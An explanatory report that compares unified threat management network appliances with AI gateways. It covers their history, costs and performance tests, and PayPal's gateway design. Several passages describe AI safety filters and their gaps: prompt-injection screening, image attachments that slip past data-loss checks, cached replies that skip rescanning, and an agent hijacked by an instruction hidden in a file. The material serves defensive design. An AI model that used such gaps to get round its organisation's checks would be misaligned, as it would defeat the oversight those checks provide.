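# Unified threat management and the single AI safety gateway: why defences are bundled, and whether bundling concentrates failure

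## What a unified threat management appliance and an AI gateway each do

A unified threat management (UTM) appliance is one network device that combines at least a firewall, intrusion prevention and gateway antivirus, usually with web and spam filtering. Organisations install it where their network meets the internet. The typical buyer is a small or midsize business, according to Gartner's *Magic Quadrant for Unified Threat Management (SMB Multifunction Firewalls)* of June 2017. An AI gateway is a service that carries all of an organisation's requests to AI models, along with the replies, and can apply access rules, filters and logging to them.

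When a unified threat management appliance or an AI gateway fails, the organisation using it may lose the service, because no traffic moves, or the protection, because traffic moves unchecked. Either can happen because both systems work inline, meaning that traffic must pass through them. Both also follow a policy, which is the set of rules and settings that determine what the system allows, changes or blocks. A wrong policy can do as much damage as a failed power supply. Whether a fault stops traffic or lets it through unchecked depends on what the checks are and where each one sits.

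### One connection through an appliance

Suppose an employee clicks a link and the browser starts to fetch a file from a website. The appliance first checks the connection against its firewall rules. According to *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a 2009 handbook from the US standards agency NIST, a basic rule tests the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the ports (numbers that identify the service at each end) and the direction of traffic. Most firewalls also keep a table of open connections and drop packets that are marked as part of one but match no entry. The rules block connections that the organisation has not allowed, but they do not inspect content, so a permitted website can still deliver an infected file.

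The content checks need readable traffic, but much web traffic is encrypted. An appliance can act as a proxy, ending the employee's connection at the appliance and opening a second one to the website. It decrypts the data passing between the two connections, examines it and encrypts it again. Some proxies pass data that they cannot decrypt straight through to the application, and NIST advises organisations to decide in advance whether to permit or block such traffic.

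Fortinet's *UTM/NGFW packet flow*, a manufacturer's account of its own appliances, gives the order of what follows. The decrypted traffic goes to the intrusion-prevention engine, which compares it with signatures, or descriptions of known attacks. This catches, for example, an attempt to exploit a published flaw in a server. The same engine can apply application control, which catches barred programs such as a chat client running over the port normally used for web pages. The traffic then returns to the proxy, which extracts whole files and pages and runs the remaining checks on them:

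- Data-loss prevention catches confidential data, such as card numbers, on its way out.
- The spam filter catches junk mail.
- The web filter catches visits to sites that the organisation has barred.
- The antivirus scan catches malicious files.

If no check finds a threat, the proxy re-encrypts the content and forwards it. Otherwise, it can block the content and show the employee a notice instead.

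The order has consequences that an administrator may not expect. mriswan, a Fortinet employee, notes on the company's support forum that exempting a web address from the web filter, perhaps only to unblock a site, also exempts it from the antivirus scan by default. That mistake would be hard to make with two separate products, because an exemption in one would not apply to the other.

### One request through an AI gateway

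A support worker at an insurance company might ask an AI assistant to summarise a customer's complaint and add a note to the customer's file. The assistant runs on a commercial language model, but its software sends the request to the gateway instead of to the model's provider.

The gateway first checks who the caller is and whether they may use the requested model. This stops outsiders, as well as insiders who try to use models without permission. ngrok, which sells a gateway, warns that without authorisation anyone with the gateway's address can make requests using the organisation's provider keys.

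Prompt screening comes next. A safety filter, also called a guardrail, inspects a prompt, reply or tool action and allows, changes or blocks it. Cloudflare's filter, described in *Guardrails*, checks prompts for categories such as violence, hate and sexual content, and the customer chooses whether to flag or block matches. Microsoft's equivalent scores four categories against thresholds from 0, the strictest, to 7, according to InfoQ's *Azure API Management Ships Unified Model API and MCP Content Safety* (2026). Microsoft's filter also has a separate check for prompt injection, which is text written to override the application's instructions to the model.

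Data-loss prevention does the same job here as in the appliance, catching, for example, the bank details that the customer typed into the complaint. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* covers only the text of a request and does not decode embedded images or attachments, so a photograph of a bank card can pass where the typed number would trigger a block.

If the request passes the gateway's checks, the gateway makes the model call. It attaches a provider key, the secret that identifies a paying customer to the model's provider. With Cloudflare's *BYOK (Store Keys)*, the organisation stores its keys once in the gateway, so its applications no longer send them with every request. The gateway therefore holds valuable secrets, although this step does no filtering.

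Output moderation then inspects the reply for harmful or confidential text. This is harder because models usually send their replies piece by piece, and a filter can't judge a sentence until it arrives. Cloudflare's data-loss prevention holds back the whole reply until the model has finished, which makes the user wait longer. Microsoft's filter checks the text through a sliding window. When it finds a violation, it stops forwarding the reply without sending an error message, and InfoQ points out that the receiving software has to handle the interruption. Replies can also bypass the scan without an attack. When a request repeats an earlier one, Cloudflare's gateway can serve the stored reply without scanning it again, even if the customer has since tightened the rules.

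A reply may also contain a tool call, a structured instruction for the assistant's software to do something, in this case to write the note in the customer's file. The tool-action check inspects what the call would send and what the tool returns, and can catch harmful content or injected instructions in either. InfoQ reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had extended its filter to tool calls made over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Some organisations run a second gateway for this traffic, and *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes PayPal's. The tool's result normally goes back to the model in another request, so one question from the support worker can cross the gateway several times, and an outage partway through leaves the task half done.

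The last function is logging. Microsoft lets customers record prompts, replies and the amount of text each application uses, for billing and auditing. A log doesn't block anything as it happens, but people can use it to find out later what the filters missed.

Products differ in which of these steps they include and in what order. IBM's OneShield runs its detectors in parallel, so checking takes no longer than the slowest detector (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *OneShield*). A separate component, the policy manager, then applies the customer's rules to the combined findings.

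### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

| UTM appliance | AI gateway | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Caller's identity and permitted models | Close: both settle who may connect to what before any check of content |
| Decryption | None needed | No counterpart: the application sends its requests to the gateway itself |
| Intrusion signatures | Prompt screening | Loose: signatures match known patterns, safety filters judge meaning |
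| Antivirus scan | Output moderation | Loose, for the same reason |
| Data-loss prevention | Data-loss prevention | Close: Cloudflare shares detection profiles between its network and AI products |
| Web filter | Tool-action check | Partial: a list of permitted tools resembles a list of permitted sites, but the content of a call needs judgement |
| Traffic log | Log of prompts and replies | Close, though the AI log may hold full conversations |
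| None | Stored provider key | No counterpart in the path above |

DeLuca and colleagues liken guardrails to a firewall because both sit where they can intercept live traffic. The two rows in the middle of the table where the comparison is loose are about how each works, and they matter most for what "failure" means.

A signature describes an attack that analysts have already seen, and an appliance checks whether traffic matches it. Once a vendor has written a signature, every appliance that loads it can stop that attack in that form. Signatures miss new attacks, so some intrusion systems also look for traffic that departs from the normal pattern. A safety filter has a harder task, since people can word the same harmful request in many ways and a harmless request can look much like a harmful one. The filter is often itself a language model. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free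 with Guardrails in AI Gateway* says its product uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to classify conversations.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, illustrates the difficulty. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a question about that work may share most of its words with a question from a would-be poisoner. Anthropic first released its Fable 5 model with filters that stopped almost all biology questions. The filters worked as intended, but they stopped a great many harmless questions. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained them on more detailed rules, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests.

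A safety filter can fail while every server is up and every setting is correct. Signature matching can too, but a vendor can fix it by adding the missing signature. A filter's owner has to move the boundary between what it allows and what it blocks, and catching more harm usually means blocking more legitimate work. Some parts of a gateway are more like a unified threat management appliance. OneShield includes detectors that extract personal data from text and others that compare text with a store of proprietary documents, which is much closer to signature matching than to judging intent.

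### Whose filter it is

Anthropic runs its biology filters in front of its own model for everyone who uses it, not as part of any customer's gateway. Smaller AI systems watch the requests and outputs, and when one of them is triggered, a less capable model answers instead. The filters are separate from the model behind them. For example, Anthropic released one later model in two forms that differ only in their safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with a model trained to refuse certain requests, classifiers around it, monitoring that can stop a task in progress, and later detection of abuse.

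These are provider-side filters. With a user-side gateway, the organisation that uses the models sets the policy, even where a company such as Cloudflare or Microsoft operates the gateway. A provider's filter applies to all of that provider's customers, but only to its own models, and it enforces the provider's view of what is dangerous. An organisation's gateway handles only that organisation's traffic, but it can cover models from many providers and enforce rules that no provider would know about, such as which staff may send customer records to an outside model. When a request goes through a gateway to a model with provider-side filters, both check it.

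In this report, "AI gateway" without qualification means the user-side kind. The arguments for one gateway, for separate filters and for one policy across several gateways concern how the using organisation should arrange its own defences, as do questions about gateway outages, settings for failed checks and stolen provider keys. Provider-side filters matter mainly because they may catch what the gateway misses. Much of the public evidence on how often safety filters err also comes from them, but it applies only partly to user-side filters, because the provider has tuned its filters to a few severe dangers.

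### Ways of failing

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the service or removes the protection. The only bridge to an island is an example. Organisations commonly guard against this by running several copies of a gateway, which helps when a machine breaks.

It helps less against a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several components at once. Copies of a gateway normally load the same policy, so one bad rule can disable all of them. Cloudflare's shared detection profiles create a similar link between different products. A change to a profile takes effect wherever the customer uses it, so a careless edit can weaken the checks on both web and AI traffic.

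When a check cannot finish, the system must either block the waiting traffic, which is called failing closed, or let it through unchecked, which is called failing open. A single setting can control which happens. MuleSoft's gateway software by default rejects a request if the outside safety service returns an error or takes longer than five seconds, but a switch labelled "Fail Open" lets those requests through instead.

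A gateway that fails stale keeps using the last configuration known to work. It still handles most requests correctly, but may allow something that the latest rules would block. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's gateway responds differently depending on which part of it has broken. It fails stale when an update to its rules does not load, but fails closed when a data-protection check cannot finish.

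Blast radius is the number of users, applications or defences that one fault affects. A broken filter inside one application affects only that application's users, but the same filter in a shared gateway affects every application behind it. If an outside company hosts the gateway, a fault in that company's systems can affect many organisations at once.

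## Why companies bundled their network defences into one appliance

Charles Kolodgy, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, coined the term "unified threat management" in 2004. According to the journalist Buckley, in *UTM*, Kolodgy wanted a name for a new breed of firewall that could block traffic for reasons other than its source and destination. IDC required a UTM appliance to include at least a firewall, intrusion prevention and gateway antivirus, but a company could buy one and use only the firewall. The name took a while to settle, and a press release from Fortinet (2004), then the largest seller, uses both "unified" and "universal" threat management.

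Firewalls had been gaining functions for some time. Older ones filtered traffic mainly by port number, which worked as long as each service used its own port. An administrator could block outside access to Secure Shell, a remote-login service, by closing port 22. But more and more services began to use port 80, the web port, which few companies could close. Firewall makers therefore added intrusion detection and traffic analysis. Once a firewall could examine content, Buckley explains, its maker could also add antivirus, spam filtering and web filtering.

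Several companies already sold such products when Kolodgy named them. Fortinet had launched its FortiGate appliances in May 2002. In the second quarter of 2004, Fortinet had 24.1% of the UTM market, Symantec 22.8% and Secure Computing 9.3%, according to IDC figures reported by SC Media. Some makers combined products they already owned, and others bought companies and combined those companies' products. Buckley adds that some stretched the definition by relabelling firewalls that had only one other security function.

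### What bundling was meant to save

According to Fortinet, IDC attributed the rapid adoption of UTM appliances to blended attacks, which use several methods. A worm might enter one company as an email attachment and the next through a flaw in a web server. Antivirus software can catch the attachment and intrusion prevention can catch the exploit, so a company needs both. A UTM appliance includes both, but a company could also buy them separately, and Buckley judged that UTM appliances offered little or no protection beyond that of the technologies they combined. Blended attacks gave companies a reason to own all the functions, but the reason to buy them in one appliance was mostly to save money and labour.

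Fortinet's *Form S-1* (2009), the filing for its stock-market listing, described customers who had bought antivirus, firewall, intrusion-prevention and web-filtering devices one by one and ended up with complex management and high costs. A single appliance needs one purchase, one support contract and one place in the rack. Fortinet wrote that it had designed its product to lower the total cost, but this is a seller's stated aim, not a measured result. Bundling also suited Fortinet, since subscriptions and support brought in about half of its revenue in 2008.

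Labour was the scarcer resource in many firms. Lynn's master's thesis, *Investigation of Efficient Unified Threat Management in Enterprise Security* (2011), points out that each vendor supplied its own management system, so a company with several vendors needed people who knew each one. With a single console, one person can set the rules for every function. In *Real World Requirements for Unified Threat Management* (2006), Kaspian had in mind the administrator who works on the help desk one day and as the security expert the next. Kaspian was a marketing manager at Check Point, which sold these appliances, but warned that even three or four of them could become a security risk if staff could not manage and update them together.

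Updating the defences was another recurring chore, because antivirus and intrusion prevention depend on current signatures, and web and spam filters need fresh lists. Fortinet's *Form 10-K* for 2009 describes FortiGuard subscriptions through which customers could get updates for all four. This spares the administrator from tracking four vendors' renewals and prevents one engine from going out of date unnoticed. But a failure in the update service can leave every engine out of date at once.

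The remaining savings are technical. Lynn counted four to six devices in a typical large company's defences, each of which had to identify, open and inspect a packet, adding delay. One appliance can decode the traffic once and give the result to all its engines. It can also link their alerts. If a firewall and an intrusion detector come from different vendors, the firewall may log a connection and the detector may flag an attack without any sign that both records concern the same event, so staff have to match them by hand. Engines that share a record of each connection can report the event once, with all their findings.

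Products in the same appliance do not necessarily share data, though. *The PA-5000 Series Architecture* (2011), from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, dismissed most earlier appliances as mere "consolidation", meaning several products in one box, often still managed separately. Palo Alto Networks was promoting its own alternative, but the criticism fits Buckley's account of vendors assembling appliances from the products of companies they had bought. A buyer of such an appliance would save on purchasing and rack space but might still have several decoders and unconnected alerts.

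### IDC's figures and its forecast

Most of IDC's early figures reached the public through Fortinet's press releases, which also advertised Fortinet's market share. The releases put UTM revenue at over $100 million in 2003 and, according to Fortinet (2005), at over $330 million in 2004. *All Your Security, Baked Into One Appliance* (Joyce, 2005) also cites IDC but gives about $205 million for 2003. The lower figure is probably right, because IDC reported growth of 200% in 2004, which means revenue tripled, and a third of $330 million is $110 million.

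IDC forecast in 2004 that UTM would take 58% of a $3.45 billion market by 2008, or about $2 billion. According to Fortinet's listing documents, IDC later put UTM revenue at $1.3 billion for 2007 and expected it to grow by 22.3% a year until 2012. At that rate, revenue in 2008 would have been about $1.6 billion, roughly a fifth below the 2004 forecast.

The forecast of a 58% share is harder to judge because the share depends on what counts as the market. In Western Europe, IDC recorded UTM revenue of $114.3 million for the third quarter of 2009. That was 30% of IDC's total for all security appliances that quarter, which the Dutch trade publication Computable gives as $377.4 million. Internet News' *UTM Leads Growing Network Security Appliance Market in 4Q12* (2013) puts the worldwide share at 35% at the end of 2012. The forecast looks badly wrong on these numbers.

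Fortinet's 2004 release, however, compared UTM only with traditional firewall/VPN appliances, which are firewalls that can also set up encrypted links between sites. Those earned $72.5 million in the same European quarter. If the forecast covered only these two kinds of product, UTM's share in Western Europe was 61%, slightly more than IDC had predicted for the world a year earlier. One region in a recession year is weak evidence, but IDC was clearly right about the direction. UTM revenue grew by 34.3% in the last quarter of 2012 while firewall/VPN revenue fell. TMCnet's *UTM and Strong Regional Markets Drive Security Appliance Growth in Q4 2018* (2019) reported that in the last quarter of 2018 UTM was the largest segment of the market and still growing by 19.7% a year.

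### Who bought the appliances

Small and midsize firms had the most to gain from a single purchase and a single console. Gartner, which defined midsize as typically 100 to 1,000 employees, found that such firms valued browser-based management, settings that staff could learn quickly, built-in reports and documentation in their own language. Gartner acknowledged that putting the controls in one appliance brought compromises in performance, protection against attacks and features, but many smaller firms accepted them.

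Companies bundled their network defences partly because a firm with one general administrator was unlikely to buy and run four excellent separate products. For such a firm, mediocre antivirus scanning at the gateway was better than none. Computerworld reported IDC figures for Western Europe in 2008 that showed many smaller customers choosing UTM appliances in place of low-end firewalls.

The claim that small firms were the main buyers depends partly on how UTM is defined. Gartner counted a product as UTM only if small or midsize businesses used it, and it assigned the firewalls in large companies' branch offices to a separate enterprise market. IDC defined UTM by a product's functions, so it counted large buyers too. In the same 2008 figures, IDC found that high-end appliances with several security functions were driving the market, particularly among companies with more than 10,000 employees.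 Fortinet claimed most of the Fortune Global 100, a list of the world's largest companies, as customers. However, it said in 2004 that its large customers used different combinations of the appliance's seven functions, and that some used it only for antivirus and content filtering alongside an existing firewall.

Many large companies bought similar products sold as next-generation firewalls. Palo Alto Networks launched its first models in 2007 and promoted their ability to recognise an application from its traffic instead of its port number. The difference mattered in Joel Snyder's tests of UTM firewalls for the magazine Network World, described in *Why does unified threat management work so slowly?* (Burns and Snyder, 2007). Snyder found the firewalls outstanding at catching viruses from a web server on port 80, but they missed the viruses entirely when the server was moved to another port.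 To save processing power, the makers had administrators list which applications to scan and on which ports, so an attacker could get round most of the protection by adding ":81" to a link.

Palo Alto's firewalls also offered intrusion prevention, antivirus and web filtering, so their functions became much like those of a UTM appliance. In 2017 Gartner still expected the two markets to stay distinct until at least 2020, because large companies needed more complex procedures for managing policy and bought at different prices. By the time a later Fortinet annual report used the combined label "UTM/Next Generation Firewall" for the technologies in its appliances, the two names distinguished types of customer more than types of appliance.

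### What buyers gave up

In its 2009 firewall guidelines, NIST wrote that a UTM appliance reduces complexity by making a single system responsible for several security objectives, and that policy is easier to set and maintain on one system than on several in the same place. But that system must have every feature the organisation needs, and enough processing power and memory to run them all together. NIST expected the balance to favour a UTM appliance for some organisations and multiple firewalls at the same location for others.

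The demand for processing power was the easiest drawback to measure. Basic firewall rules need so little of it that in 2007 a product costing less than $1,000 could apply them at nearly 100 megabits per second (Mbps), according to Burns and Snyder. Antivirus scanning and intrusion prevention must compare the whole stream with many thousands of signatures. Antivirus scanning also uses memory and adds delay because the firewall must queue files before it can scan them, according to Network Computing's *Unified Threat Management*. In Snyder's tests, switching on the extra functions typically cut speed to a tenth of what it was without them.

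Smithers, in *Unify Network Protection*, reports a test of four large appliances from around 2008 by the testing company Miercom, which Smithers ran. The results for one of them, SonicWALL's NSA E7500, show the cost of each function:

| Functions switched on | Throughput |
|---|---|
| Firewall alone | 1,000 Mbps |
| Firewall and intrusion prevention | 824 Mbps |
| Firewall and antivirus | 627 Mbps |
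| Firewall, intrusion prevention and antivirus | 475 Mbps |

The speed fell by more than half, and the real loss may have been greater because the test could not measure speeds above 1,000 Mbps. SonicWALL itself reported 1,700 Mbps for the appliance with its UTM functions running, more than three times what Miercom recorded.

How much an appliance slowed down depended heavily on its settings. When Network World tested a Nokia appliance running Check Point's software in 2007, turning on intrusion prevention at its default settings reduced throughput from 1,003 to 993 Mbps. The settings that Check Point recommended for protecting servers reduced it by 85%. A buyer who tested only the default settings would have concluded that intrusion prevention barely affected speed. Across all the appliances in that test, 36 of the 56 results with UTM functions switched on were 250 Mbps or less, although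 eight of the 14 appliances had easily exceeded 1,000 Mbps as plain firewalls.

Two of the appliances Miercom tested stopped passing traffic. When the testers enabled antivirus in every zone of the network on Juniper's SSG-550, memory use rose to about 100% and throughput dropped to zero. Throughput had reached 1,000 Mbps with antivirus off in some zones, so restoring service meant giving up some protection. WatchGuard's appliance misclassified the heavy test traffic as an attack intended to overload it and blocked everything. Bundling concentrated the failure especially in the Juniper case, where the antivirus scanner used up memory that the firewall also needed.

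The individual functions were often weak as well. In *'All-in-one' firewalls fall short*, Snyder (2007) tested 13 products and praised their firewalls, but found the antivirus and intrusion prevention in most of them not particularly strong. In one of Miercom's attack tests, the Fortinet, Juniper and SonicWALL appliances blocked between 44% and 50% of the threats. The WatchGuard appliance, which worked as a proxy and refused all traffic the administrator had not allowed, blocked 99%. Smithers describes this approach as slower but more secure.

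WatchGuard's result suggests that a bundle need not be weak. Snyder's tests suggest the same, since IBM's appliance excelled at intrusion prevention and Fortinet's at antivirus. But no product was best overall, and a buyer who wanted the best of each function could not get it in one box. Neither tester tested stand-alone products against the same attacks, so the results can't show how much protection a buyer lost by bundling. Smithers suggested that large companies might want to consider separate network and endpoint security products.

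A company with separate products can replace a poor virus scanner and keep its firewall, but the owner of an appliance may have to wait for the manufacturer to improve the scanner. Joyce reports that critics, who were software vendors, called appliances a form of lock-in that was hard to upgrade quickly. A Fortinet spokeswoman replied that customers kept the hardware and updated the software on it. Both sides had a commercial interest. Her reply addresses the problem of outdated software, but not that of a customer who wants another company's scanner.

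An appliance at the edge of the network is also a single point of failure for everything behind it. To guard against hardware faults, both the Fortinet and SonicWALL models in Miercom's test had spare power supplies and fans that staff could replace without switching off the machine. Spare parts do not help when the antivirus scanner exhausts the memory or an attacker exploits a flaw in the appliance's software.

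### A chain of engines or a single pass

Engineers tried to recover the lost speed by changing how the functions share their work. In a chain of engines, the intrusion-prevention engine decodes the traffic and checks it against one set of signatures, then the antivirus engine decodes it again and checks it against another. Each engine may also consult its own policy. Many antivirus engines also act as file proxies, which collect a complete file before scanning it. Palo Alto Networks cited a Network World test in which one UTM device delayed downloads by 45 seconds.

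In Palo Alto's account of its own single-pass design, the firewall identifies the application, decodes the traffic and looks up the policy once for all its defences. A single engine then searches the content for exploits, viruses, spyware and confidential data at the same time, using signatures in one format. It scans the data as it flows through and holds back only small amounts, so it needs far less memory than a file proxy serving thousands of simultaneous downloads.

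Palo Alto acknowledged some limitations. Its engine could inspect only two compressed formats, zip and gzip, because it had to unpack data piece by piece. It was also poorly suited to blocking infected email. If the firewall cuts off an attachment partway through, the sending mail server often keeps trying to resend it, and the firewall has no complete message to quarantine. The company considered this acceptable because mail servers usually had their own antivirus, so the single-pass design relied on a separate filter.

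If a shared decoder misreads a file, every check that depends on it works from the same wrong version. Separate decoders repeat work, but one may correctly read a file that another misreads. An appliance with a chain of engines gains this advantage only if its decoders differ, and the repeated decoding makes it slower.

Network World tested the speed of Palo Alto's PA-5060, and Channel Daily News republished the results. On mixed web traffic, the firewall alone ran at about 17 gigabits per second (Gbps). Turning on intrusion prevention, antivirus or antispyware cut the rate to about 5.3 Gbps, and turning on all three did not lower it further. The SonicWALL appliance, by contrast, had slowed again when a second function was added. The PA-5060's results support Palo Alto's central claim, but inspecting content at all still cut its speed by more than two-thirds. For large web files with threat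 prevention on, Palo Alto's own figure was 8 Gbps, while Network World measured a little over 6.

A customer could recover much of the speed by turning off inspection of traffic from servers to clients, which raised the rate to 13.7 Gbps. The testers thought this was mainly useful for a firewall in front of a company's own servers. Anyone using the firewall to protect employees' computers needed to inspect that traffic, because it carries the files employees download.

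Decrypting traffic slowed the PA-5060 most. Without decryption, it passed encrypted test traffic at about 7.5 Gbps, but only because it labelled the traffic as encrypted and did not inspect the contents. With decryption, it ran at 986 Mbps as a firewall and 108 Mbps with every function on. The lower figure was less than a hundredth of its speed as a plain firewall on unencrypted traffic. The testers suggested that companies needing faster decryption consider a separate appliance built for that purpose.

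## The case for one gateway in front of AI models

Many buyers of unified appliances had one administrator and too many products, whereas organisations that turn to an AI gateway more often have many teams, each connecting its own application to a model and deciding what to check. One team may screen prompts for personal data, another may screen only replies, and a third may do neither because it is rushing to release. If the security staff decide that customers' bank details must not leave the company, they have to persuade every team to build the check and then confirm that each one works. With a single gateway, they write the rule once and it applies to every application behind the gateway, even if the application's developers don't know about the rule.

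The case for one gateway is stronger when the rules change often. InfoQ's *An Evolutionary Architecture Pattern for Managing AI's Pace of Change*, written by participants in the site's programme for software architects, points out that attackers keep finding new ways round AI filters, and that checks scattered across applications take longer to update. If someone discovers a wording that defeats a prompt-injection filter, a company with a separate filter in each of its 40 applications has to change, test and release all 40, and it stays exposed until the slowest team finishes. With one gateway, it would have only one filter to change. The architects based their reasoning mostly on experience with ordinary API gateways, since their own organisations were still at early stages of AI adoption.

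In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when different kinds of controls, such as identity systems, guardrails, approval steps and audit tools, each have their own rules, the controls duplicate one another's logic and enforce it inconsistently. They all work for SuperAgentX AI, and they support this point with argument, not with data from organisations.

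IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) draws on a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Only 40% reported using access controls on AI models and data. About one in five had suffered an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls. IBM sells security products, and the sample leaves out organisations that avoided a breach. The causes also frequently included compromised APIs, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services, which a gateway might not have fixed. The figures suggest that many organisations have no AI access rules, but they don't show how much the rules vary between teams in the same organisation.

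### Checking every access

The case for one gateway draws on an old principle of computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed "complete mediation" among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised scepticism towards designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. Cloudflare serves stored replies without scanning them, which carries a similar risk.

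Repeated checks are especially useful for AI agents, because an agent can change its behaviour partway through a task. InfoQ gives a sample policy under which a code-review agent may read code and comment on proposed changes, but may not merge them or read stored secrets. If someone hides an instruction in a file and the agent follows it, the agent's credentials are still valid. A gateway that checks each action can refuse the agent's attempt to merge something, although it does not prevent the hijack.

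Forty applications could satisfy complete mediation without a gateway if each checked every request correctly. One gateway is more practical because an organisation can more easily confirm that all its traffic passes one point than that 40 teams have each built a sound check. The organisation still has to confirm this, because an AI gateway handles only the requests that applications send to it. A network appliance sits on the connection to the internet, so office traffic normally has no other way out, but a developer with a provider key can call the model directly. The organisation has to close that route, for example by keeping provider keys away from developers or by blocking the providers' addresses at the firewall.

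Two of the other principles count against a large shared gateway. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because ordinary use rarely reveals an unwanted way in. They also wanted to minimise mechanisms that all users share and depend on, so that a mistake would harm fewer users. They offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so the conflict calls for a careful review of the gateway but does not rule it out.

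### How PayPal's gateway works

In October 2026, Sasidharan and colleagues described the gateway that PayPal runs in front of its AI models. They accept that connecting an application directly to a provider works for one team and one model. With thousands of engineers and hundreds of applications, they found four problems:

- **Keys.** Long-lived provider keys spread across applications, and no central place existed to limit, replace or revoke them.
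- **Formats.** Developers wrote each application for one provider's message format, so trying another provider's model meant changing the code.
- **Spending.** Costs built up separately for each key and provider, without company-wide budgets or early warnings.
- **Oversight.** Each application authenticated callers, logged requests and protected data differently, so neither the security staff nor the finance staff could examine all the AI traffic together.

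Keys leak at many other companies too. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Public commits on the code-hosting site GitHub grew by 43%, so more code probably explains only part of the rise. GitGuardian sells tools that detect such leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions, about the company's 2024 figures, that detecting a secret does not establish that it still worked or that anyone misused it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), which was not specific to AI, counted only working keys and found 1,748 exposed on the web, for 14 popular services.

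PayPal built its gateway on Envoy, a widely used proxy, and split the work between the proxy and a control service outside it. The control service gathers the information needed for access decisions from other systems, such as the caller's identity, position in the company and spending so far. The proxy holds each request while the control service authenticates the caller, looks up the requested model, checks whether the caller may use it, obtains a credential for the provider and applies any spending limits. The rules are in a separate policy engine, and every copy of the gateway is designed to use the same version of them.

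The second component, a translation filter, runs inside the proxy. It converts the request into the provider's format and converts the reply back, piece by piece, as it arrives. It also counts the tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. A streamed reply can contain thousands of pieces, and sending them to an outside service would add a network trip for each one. PayPal therefore keeps this work in the proxy, and the control service runs again only at the end of the reply, when it calculates and records the cost.

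Converting directly between *N* formats would take *N*(*N* − 1) converters, or 20 for five formats. PayPal instead translates every format into and out of one common internal format, which takes five translators. Adding a sixth format would take one more translator instead of ten more converters. When the application and the provider already use the same format, the gateway can usually skip the conversion, which preserves features that the common format might lose.

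PayPal's developers and applications hold only internal credentials, which the control service matches with a credential for the provider. The gateway never sends the provider's credential back to the caller, so a leaked configuration file does not expose it. The gateway is also harder to bypass, because a developer without a provider key cannot call the provider directly. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that a gateway with access to every provider's credentials is a valuable target.

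The same central position makes company-wide budgets possible. The gateway keeps a running total of each person's spending on each model. A budget covers a group of models over a day, week or month, and the gateway calculates how much of it the person has used:

share used = spending on the covered models ÷ limit

When spending on a group of models reaches its limit, the gateway can block further requests for those models. Suppose a developer has a monthly limit of $200 for one family of expensive models and has spent $150 on one of them and $50 on another. The developer can't use that family again until the next month but can still use cheaper models. The gateway keeps a total for each model, so if an administrator creates a budget halfway through the month, it also counts what people have already spent that month.

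Data-loss prevention combines fixed patterns with a detection model that PayPal hosts itself. The model uses context because the same number may be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. Each use of the gateway has its own policy, because applications differ in how sensitive their data is and how many false alarms they can tolerate. The gateway can block the request, remove the sensitive text, or replace it with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the reply. Removing text can spoil the task. For example, a model cannot apply an age limit if the gateway has masked the date of birth. According to the paper, accuracy varies with the type of data, so this layer reduces exposure without eliminating it.

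PayPal's rules are less uniform than the simple argument for one gateway suggests. Data-loss prevention covers only the uses PayPal has configured it for. The limits on individual models and spending apply to people, while applications follow the terms of their registration. Live voice calls take another route through the same proxy, which forwards the audio as it arrives instead of holding it for inspection. The gateway gives PayPal one place to write and apply rules, but someone still has to decide which traffic each rule covers and configure it correctly.

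The clearest support for a single point of control is how PayPal introduced its new system. Hundreds of applications were already in use, so the engineers put Envoy in front of the existing gateway and then moved authentication, credentials, translation and spending controls into the new system one at a time. No team had to change its application, because the applications already used a shared entry point. A company whose applications call providers directly would have to redirect each of them before it could make changes as easily.

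### What PayPal measured

As of September 2026, the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, according to Sasidharan and colleagues. It handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day, across more than 100 models. It supported more than 2,000 simultaneous voice calls, and engineers installed new versions more than ten times during live calls without dropping any.

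PayPal reports 99.999% availability for its own system, which would allow about five minutes of downtime over a full year. The figure uses an internal measure, "availability to business", and the paper doesn't give its formula or the period it covers.

To measure the gateway's added delay, the engineers replaced the AI model with a synthetic service that always took 110 milliseconds (ms) to respond. They sent requests from up to 2,000 simulated users. With two copies of the gateway handling 2,257 requests a second, the median added delay was 4 ms, and 99% of requests were delayed by 11 ms or less. With four copies handling 2,262 requests a second, the median was the same, and 99% of requests were delayed by 10 ms or less. No requests failed. Halving the load changed the results by no more than 1 ms, so requests were probably not queueing. The engineers did not test higher rates to find out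 when queues would form.

A few milliseconds would be hard to notice beside the time a model takes to write a reply. But the test conditions were favourable. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from memory, and the load generator ran in the same cluster as the gateway. The measurement stopped when the reply began, so it left out the time spent translating the reply.

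Most importantly, the benchmark covered authentication, model lookup, credentials and request rewriting, but not content filtering. It is like a speed test of a UTM appliance with only the firewall turned on. A detection model that reads whole prompts must add some delay, and the paper does not report how much.

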